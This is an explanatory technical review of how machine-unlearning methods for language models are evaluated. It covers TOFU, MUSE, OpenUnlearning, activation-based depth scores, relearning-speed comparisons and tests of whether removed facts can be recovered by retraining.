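*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) restricts its definition of removal to facts that are practically impossible to guess. Its example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Anyone who knows roughly what the organisation is can rule out the Middle Ages, but general knowledge can't separate two neighbouring years. Random facts are safer still, because no other knowledge can help a model guess them. Deeb and Roger generated random names with random years of birth and trained models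 on them before trying to remove them.

Random facts don't help if the options give the answer away. If a test asks when an invented beekeeper was born, and the wrong options are made by adding or subtracting a few years from the right one, the right answer will often be in the middle, and a model can learn to choose middle values. It is better to draw all four years from the same range and shuffle them. The right and wrong options should also come from the same kind of writer. HellaSwag, where people wrote the right endings and a model wrote the wrong ones, had the highest options-only score in the 2024 experiments by Balepur and colleagues, at 58.5 percent for a 70-billion-parameter model.

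Attempts to remove one cue can introduce another. For the closed-book test described earlier, O'Brien and colleagues asked Claude to keep the answers similar in length and to try not to make the right one the longest. If Claude followed the second instruction perfectly, a model could rule out the longest option, guess among the rest, and score 33 percent instead of 25. The simplest safeguard is to run the tested model on the options alone. If it scores well above 25 percent, chance is the wrong reference for that test.

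Even with random facts, the way researchers select their results can push an ignorant model's score above chance. To check that their birthdays were independent of each other, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen any of them, trained it on some and tested it on the rest. Its best accuracy was 31.2 percent, which is about what luck would produce and so does not suggest that the birthdays were related. Each score in their procedure covers 314 questions (two sets of 157), with a standard error of 2.4 points at chance. Their standard search tries six learning rates and records the accuracy after each of six passes through the data, and the best of 36 independent guessers would score about 30 percent on average. If a tested model's score is the best of many runs, it should be compared with an ignorant model's best score from the same search, which here was 31.2 percent.

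## Retrained reference models for invented facts

A model cannot have learned a fact before someone invented it, so researchers can use invented facts to be certain of what a model doesn't know. They fine-tune two copies of one pretrained model, which means training each copy a little further on a small dataset. The first copy trains on all the invented facts. The second, called the retrained model or retain model, trains on all of them except the forget set (the facts to be unlearned) and serves as the reference. The researchers then apply an unlearning method to the first copy and measure how closely the result resembles the second.

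The result is close to a matched reference because the two copies share an architecture, a pretraining run and nearly the same practice with the test format. It also takes very little compute to produce. The approach comes from two benchmarks published in 2024, TOFU and MUSE.

### TOFU and its fictitious authors

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write the profiles in *TOFU*, which cover 200 fictional authors with 20 questions and answers about each. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (40, 200 or 400 questions). In a first trial, most of the authors were born between 1970 and 1980, and their book titles kept using words like "echoes" and "whispers". A model could have learned such patterns from the remaining authors and used them to guess answers about the forgotten ones. The researchers therefore fixed details such as each author's birthplace, year of birth and genre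 in advance, and took words for the titles from a list of real books.

ROUGE measures how well the models answered by scoring the overlap in wording between a model's answer and the correct one. Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, scored 0.98 after fine-tuning on all the invented authors. Before fine-tuning, it had no information about them but still scored 0.36, presumably because many answers repeat words from the question.

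To measure knowledge more directly, Maini and colleagues compare the probability of the right answer with that of wrong ones. GPT-4 wrote five wrong versions of each answer in the same style. If the right answer is that Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction, a wrong version might say romance. The truth ratio is

*R* = (average of *P*(wrong answer)^(1/length) over the five) / *P*(right answer)^(1/length)

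Length is counted in tokens, so each term is a typical probability per token. If the right answer gets 0.5 per token and the wrong ones average 0.1, the ratio is 0.2 and the model probably knows the fact. A model that doesn't know the fact would tend to have a ratio around 1. The formula uses a paraphrase of the right answer because fine-tuning raises the probability of the exact training wording more than that of the fact itself.

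The next step compares the tested model with the retrained one by a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far apart two sets of numbers are distributed. For every value *x*, let *F*_T(*x*) be the share of the tested model's truth ratios that are at most *x*, and *F*_R(*x*) the same share for the retrained model. The test takes the largest gap between the two curves:

*D* = max |*F*_T(*x*) − *F*_R(*x*)|

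With *n* questions for each model, the formula in the paper works out to a p-value of

*p* ≈ 2 exp(−*nD*²)

This p-value is TOFU's *forget quality*. A value below 0.05 means the test distinguishes the two models, so unlearning has failed. A high value counts as success.

However, a high p-value can also come from asking too few questions. Suppose the largest gap between the tested model and the reference is at a truth ratio of 0.8, with 70 percent of the tested model's ratios below that value and 55 percent of the reference's. With 400 questions, *p* is about 0.0002 and the model clearly fails. With 40 questions and the same gap, *p* is about 0.8 and the model passes. Forget quality therefore measures how strong the evidence is that two models differ, but it is a poor measure of how large the difference is.

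Maini and colleagues checked the test on models whose knowledge they knew. These are the p-values when each model is compared with the retrained one on the forget set:

| Model | 400 questions | 200 questions | 40 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on all authors | 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0005 |
| Pretrained only | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Random weights | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.0005 |

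The pretrained model in the second row has never encountered any of these authors, so it is as ignorant of them as the retrained model. Maini and colleagues count all three of its p-values as a match, but two of them are below 0.05. This is probably because the retrained model was trained on thousands of similar questions about other invented authors and the pretrained model wasn't. Using the pretrained model as the reference would leave out this training and could make a perfectly cleaned model fail the test.

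Maini and colleagues tried four unlearning methods. On the smallest forget set, none reached a p-value of 0.05. On the larger sets some did, but they left the model useless. One model's answer about an author's plans ended by repeating the word "running". A model that produces gibberish may give right and wrong answers similarly low probabilities, so its truth ratios can happen to resemble those of an ignorant model. Maini and colleagues therefore read forget quality alongside model utility, a combined score for questions about the retained authors, real authors and general facts.

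Forget quality also depends on whether it is measured with paraphrased or original answers. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) describes a model whose forget quality, measured with paraphrases on a logarithmic scale, improved from −20.73 to −5.03 although the model still reproduced answers from the forget set completely. With the original answers, its forget quality fell to −31.05.

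Another weakness is that the test samples many questions but only one reference model, so the p-value doesn't account for differences between training runs. An earlier competition on unlearning in image models had required more than 500 trained copies, which Maini and colleagues ruled out as too expensive for language models. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) repeated the smallest TOFU task with five random seeds for the initial fine-tuning. For some methods, forget quality and utility varied across nearly their full possible range, so the same method can look like a success or a failure depending on the run.

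### MUSE and its privacy score

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text that the starting model had not trained on. One forget set contains BBC news articles from after August 2023, which are too recent for Llama-2-7B. The other contains the Harry Potter novels, which were missing from the pretraining data of the model used with it.

Their privacy score asks whether an outsider could work out that the model had once trained on the forgotten text. Models usually find text they trained on less surprising than new text. The researchers measure surprise with Min-K% Prob, which looks only at the least probable tokens in a passage. They then compare forgotten articles with held-out articles, which come from the same source but which no model trained on. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen forgotten article is more surprising to the model than a randomly chosen held-out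 one. It should be about 0.5 for a model that has seen neither. The score is

PrivLeak = (AUC_tested − AUC_retrained) / AUC_retrained

On the news articles, the retrained model's AUC was 0.47. Dividing by this value corrects for small differences, unrelated to training, between the two sets of articles. If a tested model has an AUC of 0.10, its PrivLeak is −79 percent, meaning the forgotten articles still look too familiar. An AUC of 0.90 gives +91 percent, meaning they look less familiar than text the model was never trained on. Either result shows that the articles were once in the training data.

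MUSE also scores the answers to questions about the articles by their overlap with the correct answers. Some of the news results were:

| Model | Forgotten articles | Retained articles | PrivLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8% |
| Retrained | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0% |
| NPO, held close to the original on retained text | 49.0 | 45.4 | −95.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2% |
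| Gradient ascent plus training on retained text | 31.0 | 27.3 | 108.1% |

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse, which makes the text to be forgotten less probable. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a gentler version that limits how much the model can change.

The retrained model scores 33.1 on articles it was not trained on, so here too the target should be that score, not zero. Judged by answers alone, gradient ascent plus training on retained text looks almost perfect, with a removal share of 107 percent. But it is very different from the retrained model on the other measurements, since its PrivLeak is far above zero and its score on the retained articles has halved. Plain gradient ascent has a PrivLeak close to zero, but only because it has wrecked the model, which can no longer answer any questions and assigns similarly low probabilities to all the articles.

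The Harry Potter half of MUSE shows that the right reference depends on what someone wants to remove. Its retain set is a fan encyclopedia about the novels, and the retrained model scores 28.9 on questions about the books, against 59.4 for the original. The retrained model is a sensible reference for removing the text of the novels, but it would be useless as a reference for ignorance of Harry Potter, because it was trained on half a million tokens about him.

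### Sixty models with a known answer

TOFU and MUSE each offer several ways to measure what a model knows, and the results often disagree. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, tested the measurements themselves on models whose knowledge was certain. They fine-tuned 30 models with 1 billion parameters on data that included the 20 forgotten TOFU authors, and 30 on data that didn't. (At this size an experiment takes about 15 minutes on one processor, which makes so many reference models affordable.)

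The training data varied within each group so that a metric could not succeed through some superficial feature. A third of the informed models trained on the original questions and answers, a third on paraphrased answers, and a third on biographies in the style of Wikipedia. A third of the ignorant models trained only on the retained authors, a third also trained on the forgotten questions with wrong answers, and the rest also trained on biographies of real celebrities. Training on each kind of data with five learning rates and two stopping points gives 30 models per group.

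A good metric should give the informed models higher scores than the ignorant ones. Dorna and colleagues used AUC to measure how reliably each metric does this. Lee, Kim and Jo, who developed the activation-patching method mentioned at the start, later repeated the test with two groups of the same kind:

| Metric | AUC, Dorna and colleagues | AUC, Lee, Kim and Jo |
|---|---|---|
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.947 |
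| Training-data detection, Min-K% | 0.93 | 0.907 |
| Training-data detection, loss | 0.93 | 0.902 |
| Training-data detection, loss over compressed length | 0.92 | 0.867 |
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.891 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.817 |
| ROUGE, paraphrased | 0.89 | 0.832 |
| ROUGE, with a jailbreak prompt | 0.83 | 0.757 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.816 |
| Training-data detection, Min-K%++ | 0.81 | 0.816 |
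| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.722 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.707 |

Extraction strength measures how little of an answer a model needs before it can complete the rest. Exact memorisation is the share of the answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly when given all the earlier ones.

The truth ratio did best in this group and the probability of a paraphrased answer did worst, although the truth ratio is partly calculated from that probability. A model may give an answer a high probability because it has learned the fact, or because it is good at predicting sentences about authors. The truth ratio cancels most of the second effect by comparing the right answer with wrong ones in the same style.

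Small differences in the table mean little. An AUC of 0.95 from two groups of 30 has a standard error of about 0.03 by a standard approximation. The error is probably larger here because models from the same training run aren't independent. The two teams' results for exact memorisation differ by 0.08.

A more serious limit is that none of the 60 models had knowledge that an intervention had suppressed. Each had either learned the facts in the ordinary way or not learned them. A high AUC therefore shows only that a metric can detect knowledge that a model expresses freely. Dorna and colleagues examined hidden knowledge separately, partly by comparing how fast unlearned and retrained models relearn the facts.

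Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MMUnlearning*, ran a similar test of 13 metrics on models that process images as well as text. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov comparison of truth ratios with those of a retrained model scored highest, with an AUC of 0.991, while the truth ratio alone scored 0.814. This is some evidence that a reference adds information to the same underlying measurement.

### Forgetting beyond ignorance

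Dorna and colleagues then compared eight unlearning methods on TOFU. Their forgetting score combines extraction strength, exact memorisation, the probability of a paraphrased answer and the truth ratio. They subtract each from 1, so higher means less knowledge, and take the harmonic mean, which is low if any of the four results is low. Their privacy score measures how closely the results of training-data detection on the unlearned model match those on the retrained model. The "relative to retrained" column shows each forgetting score divided by the retrained model's 0.31. Since the original model scores zero, this equals the removal share.

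| Model | Forgetting | Relative to retrained | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 0% | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Retrained | 0.31 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Trained to answer "I don't know" (IdkNLL) | 0.08 | 26% | 0.17 | 0.93 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 103% | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 152% | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Trained on plausible false answers (AltPO) | 0.63 | 203% | 0.06 | 0.95 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 313% | 0.003 | 0.79 |

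SimNPO is a simplified form of NPO that lowers an answer's probability less strongly as the answer becomes improbable. RMU pushes the model's activations on the forget set towards a random direction. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

The retrained model has never seen data on the 20 authors, yet it scores only 0.31 on forgetting, because most of a TOFU answer can be predicted without knowing anything about the author. In a sentence saying that Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of historical fiction, a competent model can predict nearly everything before the last two words from the question. To score 0.97, a model must also fail on those easy words.

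Gradient difference has therefore gone far beyond ignorance, and its privacy score of 0.003 confirms that the resulting model doesn't behave like the retrained one. Without the reference, its forgetting score of 0.97 would have looked like nearly complete removal, and SimNPO's 0.32 would have looked like a failure.

SimNPO ranks first and gradient difference last when the score combines forgetting, privacy and utility, but gradient difference ranks first when privacy is left out. Without privacy, the retrained model would score 0.47, the harmonic mean of its two remaining scores, and six of the eight methods would beat it. Since the retrained model is the ideal result, a ranking that puts most methods above it does not measure removal.

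Gradient difference overshot partly because of how it was tuned. Dorna and colleagues gave each method 27 trials and selected the settings with the best combination of forgetting and utility. They chose not to use the retrained model in this selection because a developer with a real deletion request wouldn't have one. As a result, the selection didn't penalise methods for overshooting.

For image-and-text models, Chen, He and colleagues report a combined forgetting score of 0.687 for the model fine-tuned on everything and 0.696 for the one that never trained on the forget set. Gradient difference scored 0.781, which would put its removal share over 1,000 percent. The share is this large because the combined score hardly differs between a model that trained on the forget set and one that didn't.

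### Reading the layers with the Unlearning Depth Score

All these measurements use a model's outputs. The Unlearning Depth Score, by Lee, Kim and Jo, instead compares the activations each layer passes to the next.

This method requires three models: the retrained model, the tested model and the full model, which was trained on all the facts. For each question, the researchers mark the part of the answer that contains the fact, such as "historical fiction", and ignore the predictable words around it. They give every model the same question and correct answer, and record the log-probability it assigns to each of the *T* tokens in the marked part.

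1. They copy the activations of one layer *l* from the retrained model into the full model, at the positions where it predicts the marked tokens. The remaining layers of the full model then run as usual. The average fall in log-probability is

   Δ¹_l = (1/*T*) Σ_t (*s*_t^full − *s*_t,l^retrained)

Here *s*^full is the log-probability in the untouched full model, and *s*^retrained is the log-probability after copying. A large fall means that this layer of the full model holds information that the retrained model lacks about the fact.

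2. They keep only the layers where Δ¹_l is greater than 0.05. In early layers the fall is often negligible, probably because the rest of the full model can look the fact up again from the question.

3. They repeat the copying with the tested model:

   Δ²_l = (1/*T*) Σ_t (*s*_t^full − *s*_t,l^tested)

4. They divide the second fall by the first, which gives the share of the knowledge missing from that layer. Results below 0 or above 1 count as 0 or 1:

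   *r*_l = Δ²_l / Δ¹_l

5. They average these shares, giving more weight to layers where the retrained model's activations did more damage:

   UDS = Σ_l (Δ¹_l × *r*_l) / Σ_l Δ¹_l

A model's score is the average over all questions. It is 0 if the knowledge is intact and 1 if the activations are as uninformative as the retrained model's.

Suppose the fact is the home town of an invented beekeeper, the answer is a single token, and only two layers pass the threshold. The numbers below are invented:

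| | Layer 10 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability in the full model | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| After copying from the retrained model | −0.6 | −2.1 |
| After copying from the tested model | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Δ¹ | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Δ² | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Share missing, *r* | 0.80 | 0.25 |

The score is the weighted average of the two shares: (0.5 × 0.80 + 2.0 × 0.25) / (0.5 + 2.0) = 0.9 / 2.5 = 0.36. It is lower than the simple average of 0.53 because layer 15 carries most of the information about the town, and the tested model still has most of that information. Using the retrained model's activations in layer 15 lowers the probability of the right town from 90 to 12 percent, while using the tested model's lowers it only to 55 percent.

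### How well the depth score works

On the two groups of 30 models, the Unlearning Depth Score had an AUC of 0.971, the highest of the 20 metrics that Lee, Kim and Jo compared. A score of 0.77 best separated the groups. Ignorant models from other training runs presumably often score below 1, so a tested model shouldn't have to reach 1 to count as ignorant.

They also tested it at three model sizes, using models that had trained on only some of the 20 forgotten authors:

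| Forgotten authors missing from training | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| 2 of 20 | 0.153 | 0.151 | 0.101 |
| 10 of 20 | 0.496 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| All 20 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The informative result is in the middle rows, where models that lack half of the authors score close to 0.5 at every size. The last row had to be 1.000 because its model is the retrained model itself, so step 3 just repeats step 1. The test mixes facts that a model learned normally with facts it never learned, so it doesn't show that a score of 0.5 on a single fact means the knowledge is half erased.

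Other comparisons did worse. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two models represent a set of texts in a similar geometric arrangement, had an AUC of 0.648. A comparison based on Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to each weight, reached 0.712. Both measures can change a lot even when a model loses no knowledge. The logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations directly into word predictions, did much better than either, with an AUC of 0.927.

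But the logit lens can make rearranged knowledge look missing. In one example, a model had learned to prefer "I don't know" over the right answer, "historical fiction". The logit lens showed the fact as entirely gone from layers 7 to 13 and gave an overall score of 0.80. When Lee, Kim and Jo copied the same layers into the full model, its later layers could still use them, and the depth score was only 0.21. The unlearning had apparently changed the form of the information so that the direct conversion no longer detected it.

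The depth score also varies with the type of question. In a model trained to answer "I don't know", it was 0.62 for yes-or-no questions and below 0.05 for every other type, including names and book titles. The average over all questions was 0.08, so the average alone would have hidden the high score on yes-or-no questions.

Outputs and activations can disagree in either direction. In the setting that Lee, Kim and Jo selected for gradient difference, the depth score was only 0.52. Dorna and colleagues used different settings, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but it seems that a method can push the answers far beyond ignorance and still leave about half of the knowledge readable in the activations. UNDIAL, which trains a model on its own predictions after making the answers to be forgotten less likely, had a depth score of 0.87 but scored only 0.09 out of 1 for similarity to the retrained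 model on training-data detection.

Step 4 caps each share at 1, so the depth score can't detect overshooting. A model with ruined activations and a model whose knowledge was perfectly removed can both score 1, so the score is only meaningful together with a test of general ability.

Lee, Kim and Jo also tried leaving out the retrained model, by skipping steps 1 and 2 and averaging Δ² over all layers. This ranked 150 unlearned models in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.994). A developer can therefore find out which of two unlearning attempts went deeper without any reference. But they can't tell from an average fall of, say, 0.9 whether the knowledge is gone, because an ignorant model might cause a fall of 0.9 or of 3.

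### Facts added by fine-tuning

In TOFU, MUSE and the tests built on them, the reference model has been fully pretrained and lacks only what fine-tuning added. Maini and colleagues call this a limitation by design, since it makes exposure easy to control and the reference takes little compute to train. It also means these benchmarks measure the removal of a rather unusual kind of knowledge.

TOFU contains about 150,000 tokens, which the model learns in a few passes at the end of its training. Hardly anything else the model knows depends on these facts. Beekeeping, by contrast, is scattered through the pretraining data and connected to insects, farming, chemistry and cooking. A method might delete an invented author by reversing the last small change to the weights, but no such change exists for beekeeping.

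*PULSE* (2025) makes this criticism of both TOFU and MUSE. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) tested it in models that process images and text, by applying unlearning to real faces and landmarks known from pretraining and to invented ones added by fine-tuning. The models lost the invented knowledge much faster. Success on invented facts is therefore weak evidence that a method would remove a pretrained topic, although failure on them suggests that it would not.

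The metrics may not carry over either. Copying activations between the full and retrained models works partly because both started from the same pretrained weights, so the same activation values probably represent much the same information in both. Models pretrained separately usually represent information differently. The full model might therefore be unable to use activations from a model pretrained on filtered data, even for facts that both models have learned. The fall in step 1 would then be large for every fact, which would greatly overstate the reference's ignorance. Running the same procedure on control facts outside the topic would reveal this.

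Even with invented facts, the forget and retain sets aren't perfectly separate. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that training on TOFU's retained authors alone may teach a model something about the forgotten ones.

Researchers can bring the approach closer to the real problem by inserting the texts during pretraining. *Hubble* (2025) does this with pairs of open models that have 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. One model in each pair trained on ordinary English text, and the other on the same text with added biographies, book passages and test questions. The ordinary model is a matched reference for the added material, and the two models differ from the start of pretraining.

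Six further Hubble models received the added text at different stages of pretraining. They show that a model can forget such text if later training doesn't repeat it, which is encouraging for filtered continuation. This doesn't settle whether the text was removed or only suppressed, and the added documents are much more isolated than a subject like beekeeping. *Hubble* also found that how well a model memorises a text depends on how often it appears relative to the size of the corpus, so a password that appears once is easier to recover from a model trained on less data. An invented fact repeated many times in a small fine-tuning set is an extreme case of high relative frequency.

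## Relearning speed compared with that of an ignorant model

If we train a model for an hour on a beekeeping manual and it then answers questions about bees correctly, it may have recovered old knowledge or learned the answers from the manual. A model that had never encountered bees would improve too, so improvement is evidence of stored knowledge only if it is faster than the ignorant model's. Deeb and Roger raise this problem with earlier relearning tests, which counted the training steps or examples a model needed to regain its accuracy. Such a count means little unless we know how many an ignorant model would need.

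### The relearning ratio

Dorna and colleagues express the comparison as a number. They train an unlearned model and a retrained reference on the forget set, score both before and after, and divide the reference's gain by the tested model's gain:

*r* = (reference after − reference before) / (tested after − tested before)

They then cap the result at 1, so *R* = min(*r*, 1). A value of 1 means that the tested model learned no faster than the reference, and a lower value suggests suppression. The table applies this to four imaginary models, using invented scores for the overlap between a model's answers and the correct ones:

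| Model | Before | After | Gain | *r* | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.20 | | |
| Suppressed | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Hardly changed | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pushed below ignorance | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Hard to train | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

The suppressed model starts at the same level as the reference and gains two and a half times as much, which is the pattern the ratio is meant to detect. The ratio can mislead in the other three cases. The hardly changed model still showed most of its knowledge at the start, so it had little to regain. Dorna and colleagues avoid this case by excluding any model whose score on the metric still suggests knowledge of the topic, along with any that lost more than 20 percent of its general usefulness.

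The model pushed below ignorance has the same ratio as the suppressed one, but it finishes at the same score as the reference. The first 0.30 of its 0.50 gain only brought it back to the reference's starting score. The model that is hard to train learned less than an ignorant model would, and the cap hides this. It therefore helps to report the scores along with the ratio.

Dorna and colleagues used the ratio to grade metrics on roughly 400 unlearned models. The truth ratio, which had been the best metric for separating informed models from ignorant ones, scored only 0.43 for relearning, and ROUGE scored 0.48. Many models that looked ignorant on these metrics learned faster than the reference. Extraction strength scored 0.68. The probability of a paraphrased answer scored 0.98, although it had been the worst at separating the two kinds of model. It may have scored so well partly because it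 responds weakly to knowledge in general, including knowledge that has just returned.

### Faster on faces, slower on digits

In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) ran a similar test on image-generating models. They used several unlearning methods to stop one small model from producing the handwritten digit 1 and another from producing male faces. Their references were models trained only on the remaining images. They then trained every model for 50 steps on 20 images of the forgotten kind, generated 128 images with each, and used a classifier to count how many showed the digit 1 or a male face.

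Their ratio is the other way up: the tested model's change divided by the reference's change. Values above 1 therefore suggest suppression.

| Unlearning method | Digit 1 | Male faces |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | – |
| Alternating ascent and ordinary training | 0.32 | – |
| Feature unlearning | 0.26 | 1.44 |
| Gradient surgery | 0.29 | 1.33 |
| UNO | 0.27 | 1.36 |
| UNO-S | 0.29 | 1.53 |

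(Gradient surgery removes the part of each update that conflicts with forgetting. UNO reduces the conflict through an extra term in the loss, and UNO-S alternates between the two.)

The published ratios fit whole numbers of images, which for male faces are a rise of 70 out of 128 for the reference and 93 to 107 for the unlearned models. The smallest difference, 23 images, is about three standard errors, so luck in generating the images is unlikely to explain it. All four methods therefore seem to have left information about male faces in the model, though each result comes from a single training run, and another run might have given a different gap.

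For the digit 1, the ratios correspond to a rise of 111 images for the reference and at most 35 for any unlearned model. Mandal and Gottwald take this as a sign that the methods removed the digit. The smaller rise is evidence against easily recoverable knowledge, but a model that behaved as if it had never seen the digit would have a ratio near 1. The unlearned models were harder to teach than an ignorant one, so unlearning must have done something else to them.

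Gradient ascent clearly ruined the model, which explains its ratio of zero. That ratio would be the best result in the table if lower were better. Its score on a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images, where lower is better, rose from 20.7 to 612. Most of the other methods left image quality nearly unchanged, so their slow relearning needs another explanation, which the experiment doesn't provide. The same methods also fell on opposite sides of the reference for digits and faces, for reasons the experiment doesn't show, so a good result on one dataset evidently can't replace a test on another.

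### Same outputs, different histories

A tested model might match the reference on every question and still learn the topic faster. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) deliberately created this situation in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion tokens of Korean, then trained an "oracle" with the same architecture on only the English. The oracle is a matched reference for Korean, except that it had half as much training.

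They then trained two "student" models to imitate the oracle's predictions on both English and Korean text. One started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Training minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. The divergence fell towards zero for both students, so on this text they made almost the same predictions as a model that had never learned Korean.

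The researchers then trained both students and the oracle on Korean for 500 steps. The student that started from the bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the oracle, while the one that started from random weights learned at about the oracle's speed. Both students had been trained to imitate the same ignorant predictions on the same Korean text, so the first student's advantage must have come from its starting weights.

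A second version of the experiment makes it less likely that the bilingual model was a better learner simply because it had trained on twice as much text. In this version, the topic to remove was multiplication and division, and the knowledge to keep was addition and subtraction. The oracle trained for the same 1,000 steps as the informed model, with extra English in place of the multiplication and division problems. The student with the informed model's weights again relearned much faster. The student that started from random weights had no earlier training, yet it learned about as fast as the fully trained oracle, which also suggests that the total amount of training mattered little here.

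This is a problem for any definition of removal based only on behaviour. Two models can produce nearly identical outputs while their weights store very different things. Filtered continuation has the same weakness as the faster student, because it also starts from weights that hold the topic. Even if it made a model answer questions about bees as a matched reference does, the knowledge might still be easy to recover.

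Lee and colleagues then replaced the oracle with models suppressed by ordinary unlearning. New models trained from random weights to imitate the suppressed models relearned the topic far more slowly than the suppressed models did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The result depended on the quality of the suppressed model. In the arithmetic experiment, imitation helped less with an unlearning method that left 62 percent accuracy on the problems to keep and 6.8 percent on the problems to forget than with one that left 80 percent and 1.3 percent.

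They also tried a compromise, in which the student starts from a mixture of the suppressed model's weights and random noise *N*:

θ_start = (1 − α)θ_suppressed + αβ*N*

Here α sets how much of the old weights to replace, and β scales the noise. A larger α makes relearning slower but requires more training to repair the model. At the strongest setting, the repaired model resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 percent of the compute. These results fit the idea that the knowledge survives in the old weights. However, the method saves little compute for someone who only wants a reference model.

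### Ten thousand steps on the topic

O'Brien and colleagues measured relearning at a more realistic size, in their filtered and unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter models. They trained the models further on scientific papers about the topic, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and averaged the results of four runs. They report that earlier safeguards added after pretraining failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models resisted this training for more than ten times as long as the circuit-broken ones.

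This result is most useful for judging removal as a measure of how slowly an ignorant model learns. The extra training used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original 550 billion, and a model without a foundation in the subject can't absorb much from so little text. If a tested model of the same design regained its old score within a few hundred steps of the same training, it would be hard to argue that it had started from ignorance.

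Measured relearning speed depends on the training method. O'Brien and colleagues note that tests like theirs give only a lower bound on what can be recovered, and that better-chosen training might work faster. Someone who uses a new method on a tested model should therefore use it on the filtered model too, rather than comparing the result with the published curves.

The researchers repeated the training with Wikipedia articles instead of the papers, keeping the other settings the same. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not rise. This is stronger evidence of suppression than fast learning from the papers would be, because the articles were unrelated to the topic.

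The relearning ratio is of little use when the models are trained on unrelated text, because an ignorant model gains nothing from such text. The ratio is then zero for a suppressed model and undefined (zero divided by zero) for a model that has lost the topic. Subtracting the reference's gain from the tested model's is simpler. A difference of zero doesn't prove removal, though, because some suppressed knowledge may return only after training on text closer to the topic.

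### Teaching some facts and testing others

In 2024, Deeb and Roger proposed a test that doesn't require a retrained model. They split the forgotten facts at random into two sets, train the unlearned model on one set and test it on the other. If the facts are independent, a model can't infer the year of one event from learning that another happened in 1931. An ignorant model should then stay near chance on the second set, and any large gain must come from knowledge already in the weights.

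The test follows from a strict definition of removal. Let *Y* be the answer to a question, θ the weights after the original training and *U*(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if the mutual information between the answer and the final weights is zero:

*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

If unlearning has removed the information, a different true answer would not have changed the resulting weights in any predictable way. Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so the researchers use accuracy on the second set as a rough guide. High accuracy implies that information remains, whereas accuracy near chance only makes that less likely.

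They ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B with three kinds of knowledge from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, school and university subjects, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. For each, they trained on 628 questions and tested on 157 others. The unlearning had used plain text, while the retraining and the test used multiple-choice questions. They compared the unlearned model with the original model after the same retraining:

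recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model

The recovery rate was at least 88 percent for every unlearning method tested that lowered the model's accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5 percent. Stronger unlearning didn't prevent recovery. In one case, accuracy on the material the model was meant to keep fell to 25 percent, and the model still recovered most of the forgotten years.

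The recovery rate for the random birthdays added by fine-tuning was still high for RMU but below 35 percent for the other two methods. This fits the later finding that invented facts are easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining.

The formula for the recovery rate doesn't subtract what an ignorant model would score, so a rate of 35 percent need not mean that a third of the knowledge came back. If the original model scored 90 percent, the 31.2 percent that an ignorant model reached would already give a recovery rate of 35 percent. The omission inflates high rates too. Suppose the original model scores 70 percent, an ignorant model 30 percent and the unlearned model 61.6 percent. The recovery rate is 88 percent, but the unlearned model has closed only 79 percent of the gap between the ignorant model's score and the original's.

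The test works without a retrained model only if the facts are independent, and Deeb and Roger confirmed this with an ignorant model only for the birthdays. For the other datasets, they relied on how they had selected and grouped the questions. A model that trains on hundreds of biology questions could still learn something that helps it answer the rest. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues released a year later could be used to check this for WMDP.

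In one difficult trial, the test did detect knowledge that was certainly still stored. Deeb and Roger taught a model a set of birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98 percent accuracy. They then froze those layers and ran the unlearning on the second half, while training the model to keep other birthdays. Accuracy fell to 35 percent on the birthdays to be forgotten and stayed at 82 percent on those to be kept. Retraining on some of the forgotten birthdays soon brought accuracy on the rest of the forgotten ones back to 83 percent.

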